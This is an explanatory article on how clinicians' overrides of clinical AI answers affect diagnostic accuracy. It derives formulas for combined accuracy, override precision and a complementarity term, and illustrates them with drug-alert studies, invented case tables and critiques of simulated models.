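# When clinicians can overrule an AI: expected accuracy and the complementarity term

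## What it means for a clinician to overrule an AI

Many clinical AI systems propose an answer to a medical question, for instance whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a new prescription will interact harmfully with a drug the patient already takes. A clinician then makes the final decision and can override the AI by choosing a different answer. The accuracy of the final decisions depends on how accurate the AI and the clinician each are, and on which of the AI's answers the clinician overrides.

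Suppose a patient with a persistent cough has a chest CT, and the AI labels the scan normal. The radiologist sees a small shadow near the top of the right lung, thinks it could be an early cancer and asks for a follow-up scan. Only one conclusion goes into the record, and she overrides the AI by writing "abnormal". If she had looked again, decided the shadow was a blood vessel and signed the scan off as normal, she would not have overridden the AI, even though she had briefly doubted it.

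A clinician may also overrule an AI that flags disease. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who takes a thyroid nodule for a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. An endocrinologist who overrides it must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and faces liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The radiologist who overrules a "normal" reading takes a smaller personal risk, since her worst error is an unnecessary second scan. A count of right and wrong decisions ignores this difference because it treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as one error each.

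### Ground truth and the four combinations

Judging an override requires a ground truth, the answer established by later or better evidence, such as a biopsy, the patient's course over the next two years or a panel of experts. Accuracy is the share of cases in which an answer matches the ground truth. AI accuracy, *a*, is the AI's accuracy when working alone, and clinician accuracy, *h*, is the clinician's accuracy when working alone. Combined accuracy, *t*, is the accuracy of the final decisions when the clinician can overrule the AI.

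The two averages *a* and *h* conceal how the errors fall. On any case the AI is right or wrong, and so is the clinician, which gives four combinations. Here they are for an invented set of 1,000 scans with *a* = 0.90 and *h* = 0.85:

| | Clinician alone right | Clinician alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| **AI wrong** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

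The reason to allow overrides is the 70 scans that the AI gets wrong and the clinician gets right. The risk comes from the 120 scans that the AI gets right and the clinician gets wrong, where following the clinician's own view would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The accuracies *a* and *h* do not determine these two counts. The same accuracies are possible when the clinician, working alone, misses every scan that the AI misses, in which case the clinician's own reading cannot correct any of the AI's errors.

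If the only possible answers are normal and abnormal, the clinician's own reading differs from the AI's on exactly 190 of these scans, and one of the two is right each time. They agree on the 30 scans that both get wrong, so no disagreement prompts anyone to look again. When a question has more possible answers, the clinician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. For example, the AI may name one skin disease and the dermatologist another when the patient has a third. Overriding the AI then replaces one error with another. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticize proposals that assume exactly one side is right in every disagreement, because both may be wrong or both partly right.

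Ground truth can be hard to obtain, and an override can make it harder. An endocrinologist who overrules the thyroid alarm forgoes the biopsy that would have shown whether the alarm was correct, so a mistake may stay hidden for years. If she wrongly accepts the alarm, the biopsy will probably reveal the error within weeks.

Some questions may have no ground truth. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in a lung artery and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An AI recommends full-dose blood thinners, while the physician prefers close monitoring without drugs. The evidence on such patients is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. Pozzi and colleagues observe that accuracy is a better measure for diagnoses than for treatment recommendations. The quantities *a*, *h* and *t* therefore apply best to questions whose answers somebody can eventually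 check.

### When the clinician sees the AI's answer

In an AI-first workflow, the AI's answer is already on the screen when the clinician opens the case. In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician commits to an answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise their own.

In the clinician-first order, overruling the AI is different from changing one's mind. A radiologist who writes "abnormal", then sees the AI's "normal" and keeps her own answer has overruled the AI without changing her mind. If she switches to "normal", she has revised her answer and there is no override. Each case records her first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, so once the ground truth is known, a hospital can fill in all four cells of the table from its own files.

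An AI-first workflow records only the AI's answer and the final decision, not what the clinician would have concluded alone, so *h* has to be measured in a separate test without the AI. Seeing the AI's answer early can also lead to automation bias, in which clinicians accept a wrong AI answer that they would have avoided on their own. The AI-first order is attractive because it can be faster. A clinician who must read every scan in full before seeing the AI's answer saves no reading time.

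Some clinicians expect to use such tools in something closer to the clinician-first order. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 heart specialists in the Netherlands about an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease. Eight of them named clarifying or verifying the physician's own analysis as a benefit, and verifying an analysis requires the physician to have made one already. The specialists were prospective users, so they were describing intentions rather than habits.

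### The broken leg

The classic argument for allowing overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagined a sociologist predicting whether Professor X will go to the cinema on a given night. The sociologist's equation uses the professor's age, academic field and introversion score, and gives a probability of 0.90 that he will go. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his femur. Meehl thought it obvious that the sociologist should drop the equation.

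The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's sample. The sociologist can justify overriding the equation without statistics on broken femurs and cinema attendance, because he knows that a broken femur immobilises people and that going to the cinema requires some mobility.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a close medical counterpart, in which a patient tells the doctor that he has not been taking his medicine. That fact is missing from the chart and therefore from the AI's input. Other private facts are worth weighing but do not settle the question as a broken femur does. In the blood-clot case of Pozzi and colleagues, for example, the patient worries about bleeding because of earlier bad experiences with blood thinners.

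When a clinician's judgment and a formula disagree, Meehl advised following the judgment if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". A clinician who treats every unusual detail as equally decisive will overrule many correct answers.

Pozzi and colleagues review two arguments for accepting the AI's answer. Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a practitioner who takes her epistemic duties seriously will align her verdict with a superior AI's, although they feared this could harm patient-centred medicine. In 2020, Grote and Berens considered a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different verdicts on a skin lesion with similar confidence. They wrote that going along with the algorithm can seem reasonable because its training probably drew on the opinions of several experts.

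The value of an override depends largely on whether the clinician has information that the AI lacks. If she does, Meehl's argument applies even when the AI is more accurate than she is on average. The radiologist in the opening example may have no such information, since she and the AI are both using the same image. In that case, her override is only as reliable as her reading of the image.

### Clinician review as a safeguard

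Regulators and health bodies recommend clinician review. The World Health Organization's 2021 principles for AI in health, as summarised by the Asian Development Bank, hold that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers "disregard, override or reverse the output". The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the obligations on high-risk systems apply to AI embedded in medical devices only from 2 August 2028.

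In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out a related test. Clinicians should be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. This is a narrow legal test, one of four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images remains a device even if it passes this test, and so would the AI in the opening example.

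Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this approach rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention can both care for patients and detect the errors of systems whose workings they cannot inspect. They argue that this moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

The FDA accepts part of this reasoning. Its guidance excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the review test because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further, since their thyroid patient is at a routine appointment, not in an emergency.

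Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) that oversight often collapses into "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". A commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, says that for review to protect patients, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A legal right to override provides only the authority, and the rest depends on the employer. These arguments are about working conditions, and only experiments and hospital records can show how often clinicians catch an AI's errors.

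### What an override rate leaves out

The richest records of clinicians overruling software come from drug prescribing. When a doctor enters a prescription, many ordering systems check it against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and display an alert if they find a conflict. Most of these systems are far simpler than current AI, but the doctor faces the same choice of whether to follow or overrule the software. A review of 17 papers, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode the alerts in 49% to 96% of cases. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reported a similar range of 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies.

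One could read such figures as a sign that doctors ignore good advice, or that the software gives bad advice. The rate alone cannot decide between them. Poly and colleagues also collected judgements, mostly by pharmacists and physicians, of whether the overrides were appropriate:

| Alerts | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney-related dosing, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
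| Drug allergy, outpatients | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Kidney-related, intensive care, 2009–2011 | 74.4% | 27.0% |
| Kidney-related, intensive care, 2016–2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% |

In the two outpatient rows, doctors overrode alerts at nearly the same rate, but they inappropriately overrode about 550 of every 1,000 kidney alerts and about 50 of every 1,000 allergy alerts. In the intensive-care rows, overrides were more often appropriate where the override rate was higher.

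Heavy overriders are not necessarily careless either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers reviewed eight overrides of drug-interaction alerts by each of the 62 primary-care providers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Of the rest, 34 exposed patients to a higher risk of serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain drug combinations. "Appropriate" is a looser standard than "right" because reviewers ask whether the doctor had an acceptable reason, such as a plan to monitor the patient, not whether the patient came to harm.

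An override rate also combines very different decisions. Singh and colleagues, who work at a company that deploys clinical AI, distinguish five kinds of override. A clinician may have information about the patient that the system lacks, or may interpret the same facts differently. She may also agree with the recommendation but have no time to act on it that day, or her clinic's protocol may forbid it. The fifth kind comes from a lack of skill or confidence, as when a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A low override rate can be just as uninformative. One of their hypothetical clinicians accepts 95% of recommendations because she hardly evaluates them.

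The override rate also depends on the denominator. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Those alerts came from 92,272 orders, so the doctors overrode about seven alerts per 100 orders. If the absence of an alert counts as an answer ("no conflict found"), the doctors let most of the system's answers stand.

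The override rate, *r*, is the share of all cases in which the clinician overrules the AI. Override precision, *q*, is the share of overrides that lead to a correct decision. The alert studies measure a rate similar to *r* but with a narrower denominator, and their appropriateness figures are a rough proxy for *q*.

Whether the power to overrule is worth having also depends on the standard of comparison. Augmentation means that the clinician with the AI is more accurate than the clinician alone. Complementarity, sometimes called synergy, means that the clinician with the AI is more accurate than either alone. With *h* = 0.85 and *a* = 0.90, a combined accuracy of 0.88 is augmentation without complementarity, and the hospital would have made fewer errors by accepting every answer the AI gave. Whenever *t* is below *a*, the clinician's overrides have introduced more errors than they have corrected.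 According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), AI systems alone can outperform humans who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks.

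## Calculating expected accuracy when overrides are allowed

To calculate how overrides change accuracy, we only need to count the correct and wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the calculation for questions with two possible answers, such as normal or abnormal. Every case has one of four outcomes. The clinician can accept a right AI answer (a correct acceptance), accept a wrong one (a wrong acceptance), override a wrong one (a correct override) or override a right one (a wrong override).

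The final decision is right after a correct acceptance and after a correct override. The AI's own answer was right in the correct acceptances and in the wrong overrides. As shares of all cases:

*t* = correct acceptances + correct overrides

*a* = correct acceptances + wrong overrides

Subtracting *a* from *t* removes the correct acceptances, which appear in both lines:

*t* − *a* = correct overrides − wrong overrides

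This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any clinician and any AI, whatever the reasons for the overrides. Correct overrides make up *rq* of all cases and wrong overrides make up *r*(1 − *q*), which gives

*t* = *a* + *rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1)

The term 2*q* − 1 is positive only when *q* is above one half, so on yes/no questions overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them are right. The override rate determines the size of the gain or loss. Clinician accuracy, *h*, does not appear in the formula, so a clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it if she overrules it mostly when it is wrong.

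Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is right on seven cases out of ten and a person who overrides three of its answers. The override rate is always 30%, but the final score is ten out of ten if all three overrides are correct, eight if two are, six if one is, and four if none are.

A person who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones overrides at random. Her override precision is then the AI's error rate, 1 − *a*, which is below one half if the AI is right more than half the time. In the ten-case example, overriding three answers at random lowers expected accuracy from 70% to 58%, but she still has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. With 100 cases, an AI that is 60% accurate and only five random overrides, the chance is about 31%. A small study in which people narrowly beat the AI is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise its errors.

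The identity also limits how often a clinician can usefully overrule the AI. The AI is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of cases, and correct overrides cannot outnumber AI errors. Once the override rate exceeds 2(1 − *a*), more than half of the overrides must be wrong. If the AI is 90% accurate, a clinician who overrules more than 20% of its answers will lower accuracy. A hospital that knows the AI's accuracy on its own patients can run this check without reviewing any overrides.

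Anyone who knows *a*, *r* and *t* for a yes/no task can also solve the formula for *q*. Schoeffer and colleagues did the equivalent for two published experiments, neither of them medical. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI's accuracy was about 67.4%. Participants overrode 14.1% of its answers and reached 61.5% accuracy, which means that 4.1% of all decisions were correct overrides and 10.0% were wrong ones. In an earlier experiment of Schoeffer's own, the AI was weaker, at 57.1%, and participants who saw no explanations overrode it far more often, on 40.4% of the answers. Correct overrides made up 21.4% of all decisions and wrong ones 19.0%, so these participants beat the AI by 2.4 percentage points.

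### An example with 1,000 cases

Consider 1,000 yes/no cases, again invented, in which the AI is 85% accurate and the clinician working alone is 80% accurate:

| | Clinician alone right | Clinician alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| **AI wrong** | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose the clinician accepts the AI's answer on all 750 cases where her own view matches it. On the other 250, she sometimes defers to the AI because she doubts herself or finds its answer plausible on a second look. She overrules the AI on 80 of the 100 cases in which only she is right, and on 60 of the 150 in which only the AI is right.

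She overrode the AI in 140 cases, so *r* is 0.14 and *q* is 80/140, or about 0.57. The final decisions are right in the 700 cases that both got right, the 80 in which she corrected the AI and the 90 in which she accepted the AI's correct answer over her own. That makes 870 correct decisions, which raises accuracy from 85% to 87%. The formula gives the same result: 0.85 + 0.14 × (2 × 0.571 − 1) = 0.87.

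The gain depends on which of the 250 disagreements she overrides. If she had overridden the AI in all of them, she would have been right in 100 and wrong in 150, and accuracy would have fallen to 80%, her own level. If she had somehow overridden it only in the 100 cases where she was right, accuracy would have reached 95%. That is the maximum, because she and the AI were both wrong in the other 50 cases.

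### More than two possible answers

The one-half rule fails when a question has more than two possible answers, because an override can replace one wrong answer with another. This counts as a wrong override but doesn't change accuracy.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, give accounting that covers this case. They study language models that solve competition mathematics problems, not clinicians, but the arithmetic is the same. They count an override as a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and as a regression if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The change in accuracy is

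override rate × (share of overrides that are rescues − share that are regressions)

The share of rescues is the override precision, *q*. If *w* is the share of overrides that swap one wrong answer for another, the regressions make up the remaining 1 − *q* − *w*, and the formula for combined accuracy becomes

*t* = *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1 + *w*)

Suppose a dermatologist overrules an AI on 100 of 1,000 skin lesions. Forty of her overrides correct a wrong diagnosis, 25 replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and 35 replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Although only 40% of her overrides are right, she adds a net 15 correct diagnoses, which raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. On a yes/no question, the same override rate and precision would have lowered accuracy by two points. Because 35% of her overrides leave accuracy unchanged, the break-even precision falls from 50% to 32.5%.

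To apply this version, a hospital has to record whether the AI's answer was right for each override, as well as whether the final decision was right. The net effect is easier to calculate because it needs only the total number of correct AI answers and the total number of correct final decisions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors each read 100 images with AI help and chose between two diseases and "neither". The AI alone was right on 95 images, so accepting its answer every time would have produced 1,235 correct readings out of 1,300. The doctors produced 1,171, so their regressions outnumbered their rescues by 64, however many wrong-for-wrong swaps they made.

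### Why a more accurate AI requires more selective overriding

Override precision depends partly on the clinician and partly on how many errors the AI leaves for her to find. To separate the two, let *s* be the share of the AI's errors that she overrules and *f* the share of its right answers that she overrules. On yes/no questions the gain over the AI is

*t* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*s* − *af*

In the 1,000-case example, she overruled 80 of the AI's 150 errors, so *s* is 53%. She also overruled 60 of its 850 right answers, so *f* is 7%. The gain is 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02, the same two percentage points as before. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the formula still holds if *s* counts only the errors she replaces with the right answer.

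The gain is positive when

*s*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for every wrong one. At 80% accuracy it is 4, so the clinician must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. This threshold rises to 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. In the example, the AI is 85% accurate, so the threshold is about 5.7, and the clinician's ratio is about 7.6.

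An override resembles a positive result on a test for AI error, and when errors are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, discussed base rates in psychological testing. They objected that publications on tests almost never reported how common the condition was, which made it hard to know whether a test produced more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone.

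The next table pairs AIs of different accuracy with a clinician who always overrules 50% of an AI's errors and 5% of its right answers. The counts are for 10,000 yes/no cases.

| AI accuracy | Ratio *s*/*f* needed | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Override precision | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | above 4 | 1,000 | 400 | 71% | 86.0% |
| 90% | above 9 | 500 | 450 | 53% | 90.5% |
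| 95% | above 19 | 250 | 475 | 34% | 92.8% |
| 99% | above 99 | 50 | 495 | 9% | 94.6% |

The clinician's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in every row, with a ratio of 10. She adds six points to the accuracy of the weakest AI and half a point to that of the 90% AI, but takes more than four points off the strongest. Combined accuracy still rises from row to row, so patients do better with a better AI. When the AI is at least 95% accurate, though, they would do better still if she accepted all its answers. With the 99% AI, even a clinician who caught every error would have to accept about 99% of its right answers to break even.

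The clinician could respond by requiring stronger grounds before she overrules the AI. Ma and Zhang tested a similar rule with a language model. The model wrote eight programs to solve each problem, and the programs' answer replaced its original answer only if enough of them agreed. Raising the requirement from five programs to six reduced regressions (right answers replaced by wrong ones) from 0.67 per 100 problems to none, while rescues (wrong answers replaced by right ones) fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. But when a more accurate second model supplied the alternative answers, raising the requirement from five of eight to all eight cut rescues from 9.04 per 100 to 0.52. A strict clinician likewise avoids wrong overrides partly by giving up correct ones. How many correct ones she gives up for each wrong one she avoids depends on how well her confidence tracks the AI's errors.

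Clinicians may also find it harder to catch half of the errors as errors become rarer. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking highly accurate output can take more work than checking poorer output. If that applies to clinicians reviewing an AI, *s* falls as *a* rises, and the lower rows of the table are too optimistic.

### Forecasting accuracy before an AI is in use

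The identity describes decisions clinicians have already made. To forecast accuracy before choosing an AI, a hospital needs assumptions about how clinicians will respond to the AI's right and wrong answers.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the clinician-first order and yes/no questions. They assume that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, and that the person and the AI make their errors independently. Let *u* be the share of right opposing advice that people adopt and *v* the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt. Then

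*t* = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *v*) + (1 − *h*)*au*

The three parts of expected accuracy are the cases both get right, the cases where the clinician rightly keeps her own answer, and the cases where she rightly switches to the AI's. Using ten datasets, four of them medical, Berger and colleagues estimated that people adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer only 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice that contradicted it 80% of the time.

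A clinician with *h* = 0.85 who behaved this way would reach about 88% with an AI that is 90% accurate, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI. With an AI that is 80% accurate, she would reach about 86%, better than either alone. Her overrides stop helping once the AI's accuracy passes about 87%. The response rates are measured averages over very different tasks, from colonoscopy to spotting fake videos, so the 87% threshold is only a rough guide for any one clinic. The independence assumption is easier to remove, because a hospital that has tested its clinicians and the AI on the same cases can replace the products *ha*, *h*(1 − *a*) and (1 − *h*)*a* with the actual counts.

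#### HCCD-DS v2

Other forecasts rest on much less measurement. Kesgin (2026), in *HCCD-DS v2*, presents 15,000 simulated decisions by 50 simulated practitioners, divided among healthcare, cybersecurity and networks of connected devices. Kesgin built the dataset for testing software, such as programs that decide when to consult a human. Each practitioner has an expertise score, a tolerance for risk and a level of trust in the AI, which rises a little after a success and drops about three times as fast after a failure. The probability of an override is

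(1 − effective trust) × (1 − AI confidence) × (1 + expertise × risk × (1 − risk tolerance)) + 0.02

Effective trust is a mixture of the practitioner's trust and the AI's stated confidence, which gets more weight when the AI's explanation is better. The final 0.02 represents accidental or routine overrides. For example, a skilled clinician (expertise 0.8) with average trust and risk tolerance (both 0.5) might face a fairly risky case (0.67) and an AI that is 80% confident and gives a middling explanation. Her effective trust is then 0.65, and her probability of overruling the AI is about 11%. For practitioners with expertise below 0.35, Kesgin caps this probability at 4%, assuming that novices mostly comply.

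A separate formula gives the probability that an override succeeds:

0.52 + 0.38 × expertise − 0.12 × risk × (1 − risk tolerance)

For the same clinician it is about 78%. In the simulation, experts overrode 12.0% of recommendations, and 81.4% of those overrides succeeded. Novices overrode 4.3%, and about half of those succeeded.

Kesgin concludes that expert overrides tend to help and novice overrides tend to harm. The simulation cannot count as evidence for this, because its success formula includes the term 0.38 × expertise, which builds in most of the result. The formula also leaves out whether the AI was right, so two equally skilled practitioners facing equally risky cases have the same chance of success even if one is correcting an error and the other is discarding a right answer. On a yes/no question, their chances could not be equal, because overruling a right answer always produces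 a wrong one. The simulated healthcare decisions have three options (prescribe, escalate or monitor), but overruling a right answer could still succeed only if more than one option were right.

To show the gain from overruling, the 81.4% has to be compared with how often the AI would have succeeded in the cases the experts overruled. The experts' 76.4% success rate when they accepted the AI's recommendation comes from different cases. Kesgin drew on earlier research on trust and expertise to choose the parameters, but measured none of them on clinicians. Kesgin also describes the simulated users as stylised averages that cannot replace real records.

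#### The nursing model

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, asks how accurate an AI must be before nurses can use it safely. The simple form of the model is

error rate = reliance × (1 − *a*)

Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI. It rises with the AI's accuracy and with the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a novice on a highly complex task with a 70% accurate AI, reliance is 0.471 + 0.201 × 0.7 + 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.7, or about 0.88. Multiplying this by the AI's error rate of 0.3 gives the novice an error rate of about 26%. To keep that rate below 10%, the AI would have to be about 89% accurate.

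The simple form contains only errors that come from following the AI, so a nurse who does not follow it is always right. Tajima drops this assumption in a joint form, which adds the nurse's own accuracy, *p*:

error rate = reliance × (1 − *a*) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − *p*)

This changes little for the novice on a complex task, because she almost always follows the AI. Even if her own accuracy is only 60%, the AI accuracy she needs rises only from 89% to just under 92%. Experienced nurses on simple tasks, however, follow even a perfect AI only 57% of the time in the model. If they are right in 80% of the decisions they make themselves, at least 8.6% of all decisions will be wrong, however good the AI becomes. If they are right in only 70%, no AI can bring the error rate below 10%.

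Very little of this comes from nurses. Tajima fitted only two numbers to data, the baseline reliance of 0.471 and the slope of 0.201 for AI accuracy. The data were nine averages, seven of them read by eye from published graphs, from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.234. Tajima assumed values for the effects of experience and complexity, the nurse's own accuracy, and a further factor for nurses who are better at spotting wrong answers than right ones. That last factor is the least certain input and one of the most important. Setting it to one half lowers the AI accuracy a novice needs for a 20% error rate on complex tasks from 78% to 52%. Tajima therefore calls the thresholds illustrative and puts more weight on their order, in which novices on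 complex tasks need the most accurate AI.

The model also uses reliance differently from how the experiments measured it. The online workers' reliance was mostly the share of final decisions that agreed with the AI. On a yes/no question, every other decision is an override. If people follow right and wrong answers equally often, as both forms of the model assume, the chance that an override is right is 1 − *a*, and it cannot also be 60% or 100%. For a novice on a complex task with a 90% accurate AI, the simple form gives an error rate of 9%, whereas the accounting identity gives about 15%.

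The joint form makes more sense if "not following" means that the nurse sets the AI's answer aside and decides for herself, sometimes reaching the same answer. The joint accuracy is then an average of the AI's and the nurse's accuracy, weighted by how often each decides. This average doesn't account for a nurse who knows when to step in. The complementarity term, *κ*, measures how far the accuracy of real decisions differs from it.

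## What the complementarity term measures and what limits it

The weighted average (1 − *r*)*a* + *rh* describes a hospital that hands a share *r* of its cases to the clinician by lot, lets her own answer stand on those, and uses the AI's answer on the rest. Adding the complementarity term, *κ*, gives the accuracy the hospital actually achieves:

*t* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rh* + *κ*

It has no connection with Cohen's kappa, the statistic that medical researchers use to measure agreement between two readers.

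### Deriving the term from individual cases

For each case, let *O* be 1 if the clinician overrides the AI and 0 if she does not. Let *A* be 1 if the AI's answer is right and *H* be 1 if the clinician's own answer is right, and let each be 0 otherwise. Suppose that whenever she overrides the AI, she replaces its answer with the one she would have given alone. The final decision then scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong according to

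*A* + *O*(*H* − *A*)

This equals *A* when she accepts the AI's answer and *H* when she overrides it. Averaging over all cases gives

*t* = *a* + average of *O*(*H* − *A*)

The average of a product is the product of the two averages plus their covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. The average of *O* is *r*, and the average of *H* − *A* is *h* − *a*, so

*t* = *a* + *r*(*h* − *a*) + Cov(*O*, *H* − *A*)

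The first two terms are the weighted average written another way. What remains is the complementarity term:

*κ* = Cov(*O*, *H* − *A*)

The difference *H* − *A* is 1 when only the clinician is right, −1 when only the AI is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. So *κ* is positive when the clinician overrides the AI mostly in cases where the clinician has the advantage, and negative when the clinician does so mostly in cases where the AI has the advantage.

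The derivation also works for questions with more than two answers, because swapping one wrong answer for another leaves *H* − *A* at 0. It fails if the clinician chooses an answer that neither she nor the AI gave at first, or overrules an AI answer that she would have given herself. In those cases *κ* includes the gains and losses from her change of mind as well as the covariance.

In the example of 1,000 cases, with *a* = 0.85, *h* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.14, the weighted average is 84.3%. Combined accuracy was 87%, so *κ* is 2.7 percentage points. The covariance gives the same figure. The clinician made 80 correct overrides and 60 wrong ones, so the average of *O*(*H* − *A*) is 0.020. Subtracting *r*(*h* − *a*), which is −0.007, gives 0.027.

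Now suppose she chooses less well, overruling the AI on 60 of the 100 cases where only she is right and on 63 of the 150 where only the AI is right. The override rate is 12.3%, the weighted average is 84.4% and combined accuracy is 84.7%. The complementarity term is still positive, at 0.3 points, but combined accuracy is below the 85% the AI would have scored alone.

A positive *κ* can go with a loss because the weighted average already includes a penalty. Handing cases by lot to someone less accurate than the AI costs *r*(*a* − *h*), and her choice of cases has to earn that back. To beat the AI, therefore,

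*κ* > *r*(*a* − *h*)

The right-hand side is 0.7 points in the original example and 0.6 in the altered one. If the clinician is more accurate than the AI, the combined accuracy must exceed hers, and the condition becomes *κ* > (1 − *r*)(*h* − *a*). In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) proved an equivalent covariance condition in terms of average losses. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) gives formal conditions and empirical evidence.

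On yes/no questions *κ* also follows from override precision:

*κ* = *r*(2*q* − 1 + *a* − *h*)

When the AI is five points more accurate than the clinician, *κ* is positive if more than 47.5% of overrides are right, but overrides improve on the AI's accuracy only if more than 50% are right. In the altered example 48.8% are right, so *κ* is positive even though the overrides lower accuracy below the AI's own. A positive *κ* is weaker evidence of improvement over the AI when the gap is wider. If the AI is 95% accurate and the clinician 75%, *κ* is positive once more than 40% of her overrides are right.

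Overruling the AI at random does not give a *κ* of zero either. If the clinician in the example picked 140 of the 250 disagreements at random and overruled the AI on those, she could expect to be right on 56 and wrong on 84. Combined accuracy would be 82.2% and *κ* would be −2.1 points. The hospital's lottery does less damage because it includes many cases where she and the AI agree, so it doesn't matter whose answer counts. Actual overrides happen only where they disagree, and in those cases the less accurate party is wrong more often than right. Compared with random overruling, even the clinician in the altered example shows some discernment. She reached 84.7% accuracy, whereas overruling 123 disagreements at random would have given 82.5%.

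### Which baseline to beat

The same results look quite different depending on the comparison. The table gives the gain or loss in percentage points.

| Compared with | 80 correct and 60 wrong overrides | 60 correct and 63 wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The weighted average | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| The clinician alone (80%) | +7.0 | +4.7 |
| The AI alone (85%) | +2.0 | −0.3 |

A clinician working with an AI achieves augmentation if the team is more accurate than the clinician alone, and complementarity if it is more accurate than either the clinician or the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) makes the case for the stricter test, observing that explanations of an AI's suggestions had previously improved team accuracy only where the AI alone was more accurate than the team. Its own experiments, with more than 1,500 participants, used AI systems about as accurate as people. The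 teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. The stricter test has since become standard, and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses it as a central definition.

In 2009 Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics. As Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) report in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, it asserts that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* restates this claim of augmentation as a claim that human and computer together will outperform either alone, and says that recent results for AI working by itself contradict it. Those results contradict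 only the restated version, because Friedman's theorem can hold even when an AI beats doctors who have access to it, as long as those doctors do better with the AI than without it.

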